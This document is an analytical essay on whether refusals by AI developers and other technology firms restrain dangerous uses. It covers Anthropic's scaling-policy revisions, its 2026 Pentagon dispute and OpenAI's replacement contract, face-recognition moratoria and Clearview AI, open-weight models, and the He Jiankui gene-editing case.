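Anthropic modeled the structure of its first policy on the biosafety levels used for work with dangerous germs. More capable models belonged to higher AI safety levels and needed stricter protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies,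 called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, when Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments.

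The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the promise to pause training until adequate security was in place, but a new footnote added a wider exception. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government for regulation.

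Anthropic removed the general promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. The policy now has two lists of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever others do and a more demanding one that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

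Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. US policy had also shifted from safety towards competitiveness. Finally, some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" (Anthropic).

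Anthropic's central reason for giving up its promise to pause was the bypass critique. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, and a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly. But Anthropic gave up the promise before anything had tested it, acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

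In Version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong safety case of its own, though in the second situation it may instead proceed once its protections at least match its competitors'.

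These conditions leave out a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the most danger. An ethical commitment that lapses in such a race applies mostly when it is easy to keep.

Anthropic added some new checks in exchange. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If the company justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on policy changes, must both approve. Since April the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment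 applies. It also reduced the group of employees who must receive unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

OpenAI had made its own exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

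| Policy | What happens if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Safeguards stay, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its requirements after meeting four conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and seek regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Existing safeguards stay, but Anthropic has no commitment to delay more capable models |

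The OpenAI and 2026 Anthropic policies have opposite defaults when the company cannot tell what its rivals have done. OpenAI must keep its requirements in force until it has evidence about its rival that allows it to relax them, whereas Anthropic is free to go ahead because it is committed to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals. Companies guard their unreleased models closely, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

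OpenAI's version has its own weakness, because a promise to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards is easy to keep. The company may also have changed the clause in the rewriting that began in August 2026.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change in Anthropic's policy to mean that the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If companies adopt safeguards because the leader has them, they can adopt its exceptions for the same reason.

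### Whether to stay or leave

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that others should leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

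There is a good case for leaving. Safety researchers make a company's models more reliable and so easier to sell, and respected ones also make the company look more trustworthy to regulators and recruits. If the company would build much the same systems without them, staying may mainly help it build those systems faster and with less opposition. Alex Turner's months of effort inside Google DeepMind also suggest that an employee can change little once the leadership wants a contract.

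People who stay at AI companies can argue that somebody less worried would take their job. If everyone who takes extinction seriously leaves a company's alignment team, the company may produce a more dangerous model. Much safety research also needs access to the most capable models, which outsiders rarely get in full. An employee who sees a warning sign before a model is released can raise it while there is still time to act.

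Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk (*AISN #81*). Someone who believes both could reasonably stay at the company to work on the problem before dangerous models arrive, though another person with the same beliefs could refuse to help a company that is working towards those models.

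Bengio addressed his call to many people at once, so it could set off one of Glover's spirals of refusal. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, and another year of quiet work at Anthropic probably would not have had that effect. The danger is that only the most careful people will respond. If half of them leave and the company carries on, those who remain will have less influence.

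Whether someone should stay at a frontier developer depends largely on their job and where they would go next. An engineer who protects models from outside thieves reduces the danger, whatever one thinks of the company, while one who speeds up training increases it, even if the company has good intentions. Governments and independent evaluators also need people who understand frontier models, and a researcher who moves to one of them loses inside access but gains the freedom to publish unwelcome results. People who stay can write down in advance what would make them quit, so that their standards are less likely to slip along with their employer's.

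### Raising standards or adding a competitor

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much good a careful entrant has to do. In its simplest version, with the range of capabilities set at 1, four teams that each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster face a 75 per cent risk of disaster. A fifth such team raises the risk to 80 per cent. If the newcomer builds enough trust to reduce everyone's enmity by a fifth, the risk returns to 75 per cent, and any larger reduction makes the risk lower than if the newcomer had stayed out.

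The calculation makes Anthropic's participation look worse than it is in one respect, because it assumes all five teams choose the same level of safety. A company that wins while taking more care than the others would have does some good even if nobody copies it. The calculation may also be too favorable, because it ignores any effect on speed. An extra competitor attracts investment and gives the others a reason to hurry.

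Four kinds of evidence would help to tell a company that raises standards from one that mainly adds to the race:

- Rivals adopt practices that cost them money or time, and adopt them sooner than regulators or accidents would have made them.
- The company keeps its own costly practices when a less careful rival is close behind.
- It supports laws that would bind it more tightly than its current policy does.
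- It spends part of any lead on making models safer, and does not use all of it to extend the lead.

Anthropic's record on these is uneven. Rivals copied its framework and some of its filters, but few of the choices that required more sacrifice. Its 2026 policy no longer commits it to delay in a close race. The company wanted a stronger SB 53, but the bill it later drafted for Congress would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Mowshowitz was not sure that passing it would have been better than passing nothing. Anthropic gave up four months of its lead for the Mythos safeguards. Yet in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

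Anthropic's biological safeguards may be the next clear test of whether a careful developer can raise its rivals' standards, since they annoy legitimate customers and rivals already advertise against them. If OpenAI and Google make theirs equally strict without a law or an accident prompting them, Amodei will have his best evidence yet. But competition will have lowered standards if Anthropic relaxes its own safeguards to win biologists back.

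## Whether a refusal stops a system or only changes its supplier

Dario Amodei listed Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon among the decisions that he said had made AI safer. The Pentagon signed a new supplier within hours, so a supporter of the bypass critique would call this a case of replacement, in which one developer declines and another supplies the same system. But moving the Pentagon's work to other models took about seven months, and OpenAI said its contract kept limits much like the ones Anthropic had wanted.

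### Anthropic's two limits

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that the US Defense Department signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each contract paid up to $200 million for prototypes with uses ranging from logistics to combat. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the four companies' models on the military's classified networks, where the armed forces used it for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

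In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic had ruled out two uses of its models. One was mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values even where it is still legal, as with purchased personal data. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted.

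These limits were much narrower than the pledge Google abandoned in 2025. Anthropic was willing to support foreign intelligence work and cyber operations, and Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

Both limits conflicted with the "any lawful use" terms that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began requiring in January 2026. A senior official told Axios that the two forbidden categories had wide grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or to have Claude block something unexpectedly (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the public had to place some trust in the armed forces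 (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

If Michael was right about the law, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. Amodei also said that, as far as he knew, the limits had not slowed the military's use of Claude. The two sides mostly disagreed about who would decide which uses were forbidden, and whether a company could hold the government to that decision after the law or policy changed.

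Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign firms such as Huawei. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

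### The terms OpenAI accepted

On the morning of 27 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. Late that evening he announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its own models on the classified network. The department had quickly found a replacement for Anthropic, but OpenAI argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's.

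| Use | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No limit in dispute | No automated decisions where law or policy requires human approval |

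The surveillance terms are the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal did some good. OpenAI's first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing law defined it. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence covering data bought from commercial sources, the gap Amodei had publicly described four days earlier. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible and does not credit Anthropic, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The new wording is still open to dispute because it forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance.

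The weapons clause is much weaker because it applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI points out that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, which would stop the Pentagon from loosening the limit by rewriting its own policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* describes a related difference in the two companies' wording. Anthropic wanted human "oversight" of autonomous weapons, while Altman promised human "responsibility" for the use of force, which someone can assign after the weapon has fired.

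OpenAI trusted technical controls more than contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, on systems where OpenAI operates its own filters and has staff with security clearance. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that cloud networks could still run automated decision-making systems, though they are easier to shut off. The arrangement does address one weakness of contractual limits, which a supplier cannot enforce if it cannot see what the customer is doing.

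A contract document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit cast doubt on OpenAI's assurances. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported in September that the military had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon denied agreeing to the phrase, and OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarising the same investigation in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI*, adds that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the final contract included the phrase without seeing its text.

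OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but the other suppliers probably did not get the same protection. Google's April agreement said only that its technology "should not be used for" the two purposes. By 1 May, seven companies had signed for classified work under terms allowing "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*. They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had bought xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI. The Pentagon can therefore choose the supplier whose terms restrict it least, and the strictest contract restrains it only when it uses that company's model.

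### How long replacement took

The Pentagon signed a replacement contract within hours, but moving the work took until autumn. In February the official who spoke to Axios conceded it would be difficult to replace Anthropic quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

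The 180 days ran out at the start of September. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. Maven, the data-analysis programme that Google's employees had protested against in 2018, had switched months earlier. In early October a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

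Claude kept working during those seven months, so they were not a period of restraint. Amodei had promised a smooth handover and offered to keep the models available for as long as the military needed them. If Anthropic had refused more harshly and switched Claude off in February, it might have left the armed forces without a comparable model for weeks during a war. That would also have put soldiers at risk and given the government a much better argument that the company was dangerous to rely on.

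Michael told reporters that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he was unlikely to say that the replacement had gone badly. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, but blamed the government's software, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox. Neither remark is a fair test of the models, but nothing public suggests that the military gave up any important capability when it lost Claude.

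No public evidence shows whether the military has used another company's model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the uses Anthropic ruled out. The bypass critique predicts that it now could. The Pentagon did replace Anthropic as a supplier of intelligence analysis and planning tools, but Anthropic had been happy to provide those. Because the relevant conduct is classified, the public can't tell whether the refusal prevented these uses, delayed them or had no effect.

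### What the courts could change

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do business with Anthropic.

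Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (quoted in Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore have lifted the punishment but left the replacement supplier in place.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense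 Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged in November that a rehearing was likely, since the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The outcome matters most to the next company that thinks of refusing. Jonathan Glover hoped that each refusal would make the next one easier, but a government that blacklists the first company to refuse can make later refusals harder. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Investors seem to have been less alarmed, as The Next Web reports that the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion by May. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

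### Face recognition after 2020

Anthropic refused alone, but in June 2020 three large companies held back from a government market within four days, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the United States. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law, grounded in human rights, governed its use.

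Police forces already had other suppliers, including specialist firms such as NEC and Idemia. Microsoft said it had not been selling face recognition to American police departments. The three companies mostly gave up future sales, so the police had little to replace.

Clearview AI grew more conspicuously than any other company outside the moratoria. The New York start-up copies photographs of people from websites and social media and lets police search them by face. In January 2020 the New York Times reported that Clearview had gathered more than three billion images and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it in the previous year. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the BBC in March 2023 that the database had reached 30 billion images and that American police had run nearly a million searches.

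The moratoria don't explain this growth, because none of the three companies had sold anything like Clearview's service. Amazon's service compared a face with photographs that the customer supplied, whereas Clearview supplied the photographs too. Google's earlier restraint is more relevant. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, said that Google had built a tool for identifying strangers by their faces and had decided to withhold it. Kashmir Hill recounts in *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023) that Facebook also developed such a tool and did not release it. Clearview's founders started work about six years after Schmidt's remark, with a tiny fraction of either company's money.

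This is nearly a textbook example of the bypass critique. Two of the richest companies in the world judged a product too dangerous to release, and a small firm with fewer scruples released it. But the two companies, which had no legal duty to wait, gave the public several years in which no such search engine was on general sale to the police.

European regulators then tried to impose by law the restraint that larger companies had adopted voluntarily. They fined Clearview after finding that it had collected images of Europeans' faces without a legal basis.

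| Country | Fine | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million for failing to comply | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

The fines total roughly €100 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company has no office in the European Union and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It won its appeal against the British fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. That same month, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

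Regulators did better against organisations within their reach. Sweden's privacy authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and the police could not ignore the fine. Clearview withdrew from Canada in 2020 while the privacy commissioners there were investigating. An Illinois law on biometric data let private citizens sue. Under a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses across the United States, and in 2025 a judge approved another settlement that gave the plaintiffs a 23 per cent stake in the company. Clearview kept its main business of selling searches to American police and federal agencies.

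The three companies that held back have since acted differently. Microsoft has kept its ban on American police departments and extended it in 2024 to face recognition through its Azure OpenAI service. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021, though a Justice Department inventory published in early 2024 listed an FBI project using Rekognition to analyse images and video. In 2023, IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system did not support mass surveillance, but an ordinary reader of the 2020 letter might have expected it to turn down such a contract.

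### Open-weight models

After their suppliers refused, Claude's classified users needed OpenAI or Google to take over, and police forces needed Clearview or NEC. Someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after a refusal, because the developer cannot take it back.

Some developers who publish their work conclude that refusing to build a system would be pointless. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, synthetic images or videos that put one person's face on another's body. Contributors cared about misuse and could discourage it within their own community. But the project's licence let anybody use the software for any purpose, and they felt they had little control over what strangers did with it. Some also regarded the technology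 as inevitable and thought that if they stopped working on it, others would continue.

Glover examined the excuse that refusing makes no difference because someone else will do the work. The excuse is stronger for open-source software than for the weapons laboratory in his example, because a programmer's existing code stays available after they leave, while a laboratory loses some skill when a scientist quits. But it is weaker as an excuse for writing new features. Deepfakes spread partly because volunteers made the software easier to use, so a programmer who declines that work may delay the software's spread among people who could not have managed the earlier version.

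There is already a commercial market for language models with fewer restraints. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that within weeks of a Chinese open-weight model's release, a Californian start-up was selling a version without many of the usual refusals.

A developer that wants its restraint to hold after it publishes a model has to leave dangerous abilities out of the model, since a refusal added on top may not last. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

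Moonshot gave up some performance that it could have advertised, with no evident legal duty to do so, and published the weights in November. This is evidence that a norm against helping hackers influences developers outside the United States and developers that release their models' weights. But the reduction was small compared with the new generation's improvement. Even after the reduction, Kimi is about two and a half times as successful on the test as the model it replaced, probably because much of what makes a model good at programming also makes it good at breaking into programs. Anyone who wants the ten points Moonshot gave up can also download another company's model.

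### Speed, quality and the number of suppliers

The cases differ most in how much trouble the refusal caused the customer.

| What developers withheld | Speed of replacement | Quality of the substitute | Able suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude without Anthropic's two limits | Hours to sign, about seven months to finish | Behind in February, comparable or better by September on the Pentagon's account | At least three other American developers |
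| Face recognition for police | No gap | At least as good for most police work | Many specialist firms |
| Face search across the web | About six years before Clearview started | Good enough for widespread police use | Few at first, more as the technology became cheaper |
| A model's built-in refusals | Weeks | Close to the original | Anyone with the skill and hardware |

The number of suppliers able to build a system explains a good deal about whether a refusal stops it, but it does not explain why the search engine for faces was slow to arrive. Other people could probably have built one before 2017, but for some years nobody with the ability was also willing to copy billions of photographs without permission and sell the result. The few companies best placed to break that norm held back because they had reputations to lose. The restraint ended when a newcomer with no reputation to protect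 learned to do the same thing cheaply.

The Pentagon's position in February 2026 was less secure than OpenAI's quick signature suggests. One company's model did most of the classified work, xAI had only just won approval, and the two other leading American developers were still negotiating. Altman had said that morning that he shared Anthropic's red lines. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's wording, the Pentagon would have had to accept it, wait, or build on a weaker open-weight model. Persuading three companies is far easier than persuading every police contractor or everyone who can run a model on their own graphics card, but each of the three stood to gain a large customer by agreeing first.

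A supplier's refusal has the most force the first time, because a customer that survives it can prepare for the next one. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon now wants to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations". On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to its general AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

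A refusal can still do some good after the customer has found another supplier, if that supplier has a reputation to protect. OpenAI's employees and customers were watching what it signed, and it tightened its surveillance terms within days. Clearview had few people to please besides the police, and IBM's withdrawal gave it no reason to become more careful. A developer deciding whether to refuse should therefore consider which company would replace it and how much that company would mind being compared with one that refused.

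## What medicine shows about rules and determined researchers

A supplier with a reputation to protect may behave well because people are watching. Medical authorities also have to restrain people who work in secret or don't mind criticism, and they have run ethical review for much longer than anyone in AI, so both sides of the AI dispute cite medicine. Defenders of ethics-based governance point out that only one team is known to have produced gene-edited babies, although other laboratories could probably have tried. Critics reply that the disapproval of nearly the whole profession did not stop that team.

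### How medical norms bind

Medical norms often begin as statements of principle, much like an AI company's. They get their force from institutions that control something a doctor or researcher needs. A licensing board can stop a doctor from practising. An ethics committee can refuse a study, and in the United States any federally funded research on people needs such a committee's approval. Funders can rule out whole subjects. China's main science foundation, for example, will not fund heritable genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA and starting a pregnancy with it, so that the child can pass the change on. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance.

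Drug approval is the strongest of these controls. A company cannot lawfully sell a new medicine until a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has examined the evidence. A company that breaks the rules on research therefore risks losing the product as well as its reputation.

The other controls have gaps. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) report in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that Nature and Science rejected the team's paper, but Protein & Cell published it. They also describe weak ethics committees in Chinese institutions, with members who often hold other posts there, have no relevant training and work under little supervision.

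American rules on embryo research leave a different gap. Congress has barred federal money for most research that creates or destroys embryos, so privately funded teams have no legal duty to seek ethical review. Universities generally review such work anyway, according to the bioethicist Megan Allyse in *Scientific American*'s "Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses," but a private company could skip the review.

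### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, with large stakes in several genetics companies. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. Their father had HIV, and he intended the edit to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born later to another couple.

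In 2018, Chinese rules clearly prohibited what He Jiankui did but attached almost no penalty to it. Guidelines that the science and health ministries issued in 2003 prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that the rules for fertility treatment also prohibited altering the genes of embryos for reproduction. But the 2003 guidelines were not legally binding, and Zou and colleagues note that breaking them carried no specific charge or sentence. The punishment for breaching administrative rules in this field was often a warning or a notice of criticism.

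Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had secretly organised a team from June 2016, forged the ethical review papers, and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, according to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). They also found that the team sent other people to take the men's blood tests, because the rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. A court later found that he had also fabricated information so that doctors unknowingly implanted edited embryos, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

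The couples were badly informed too. Their consent form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research". According to Chen and colleagues, nobody told the couples that washing the father's sperm before fertilisation effectively prevents transmission of the virus, though the team washed it anyway. The editing gave neither twin the exact CCR5 deletion he wanted, and both have unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

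The ethics committee, the blood test and the clinic's doctors could each have stopped the experiment. But each relied on documents or samples that his team supplied, so a researcher willing to fake them could get past all three. Embryo editing is also easy to hide because it needs only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment.

However, He Jiankui had told several scientific peers what he intended to do, and none of them raised a public alarm in time. A norm enforced by disapproval depends on colleagues being willing to speak up, and these colleagues had good reasons to hesitate. Accusing another scientist based on a private conversation is risky, and they may have doubted that he would go through with it.

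He may even have expected praise. A central government talent programme had selected him, and the state broadcaster had celebrated his gene-sequencing machine in 2017. People's Daily Online at first called the births a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article when the condemnation began. Chen and colleagues argue that a permissive climate and a national desire for world firsts encouraged his ambition. If they are right, policy partly produced the determined researcher the critics describe, and a government that rewards firsts should expect more researchers like him.

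On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, as Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported. His colleague Zhang Renli received two years and Qin Jinzhou a suspended sentence of 18 months, both with fines. Implanting an edited embryo was not itself a crime in China, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence. *Legal reflections* compares the three-year sentence with maximums of ten years in Britain and twenty in France for similar conduct.

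Chinese legislators then turned the norm into law. Article 1009 of the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to obey the law and not to "offend ethics and morals", as *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* quotes it. A criminal law amendment in force since March 2021 made it an offence to implant edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal (BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*), with a maximum sentence of seven years.

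The government has kept adding rules. It widened the scope of ethical review in 2023, and its guidelines of July 2024 bar clinical research on heritable editing for now. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) brought new biomedical technologies in general under one set of rules from 1 May 2026. In April 2026 the health ministry published supporting draft rules, which would close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatments, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026).

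The case fits the bypass critique closely up to the birth of the children. Every relevant professional body opposed the experiment, and one capable person did it anyway. What happened next fits less well, because if unenforced norms were useless, one might expect the first success to bring imitators, particularly outside China.

### Who tried to follow

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, was the first person to say openly that he wanted to follow He Jiankui. In June 2019 he told Nature that he was considering implanting embryos with an edited CCR5 gene. He then turned to a gene that causes deafness, hoping to help deaf couples have hearing children, and argued that parents, not scientists, should decide. But he also said he would ask for permission, and in October the Russian health ministry called the use of edited embryos premature. Zou and colleagues report that he lacks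 approval and so has not gone ahead.

Rebrikov was as enthusiastic as He Jiankui and faced much the same condemnation. Ethics alone had not changed his mind, but unlike He Jiankui, he was willing to ask a regulator and accept the answer. Rebrikov was not determined in the sense that matters here, since he would not break the rules to get what he wanted.

No further births are publicly known. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* counts three children who were edited as embryos, all from the 2018 experiment, and USC's *Build-A-Baby* also calls that experiment the only known case. Others could have been born in secret. He Jiankui kept two pregnancies quiet until late 2018, and anyone who repeated his experiment today would have more reason to stay silent.

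Ethics only partly explains this restraint. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found 70 with clear policies against heritable editing and none that allowed it. The technique also works poorly. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can remove and test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so a good result may miss serious errors.

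Few people need embryo editing, either. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites a 2019 estimate that, across 19 disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing embryos is therefore only worth doing for enhancement, such as a taller or cleverer child. Many experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. So the norm has held for eight years against a fairly weak temptation, which is little evidence of whether it would hold if editing were safe and reliably raised intelligence.

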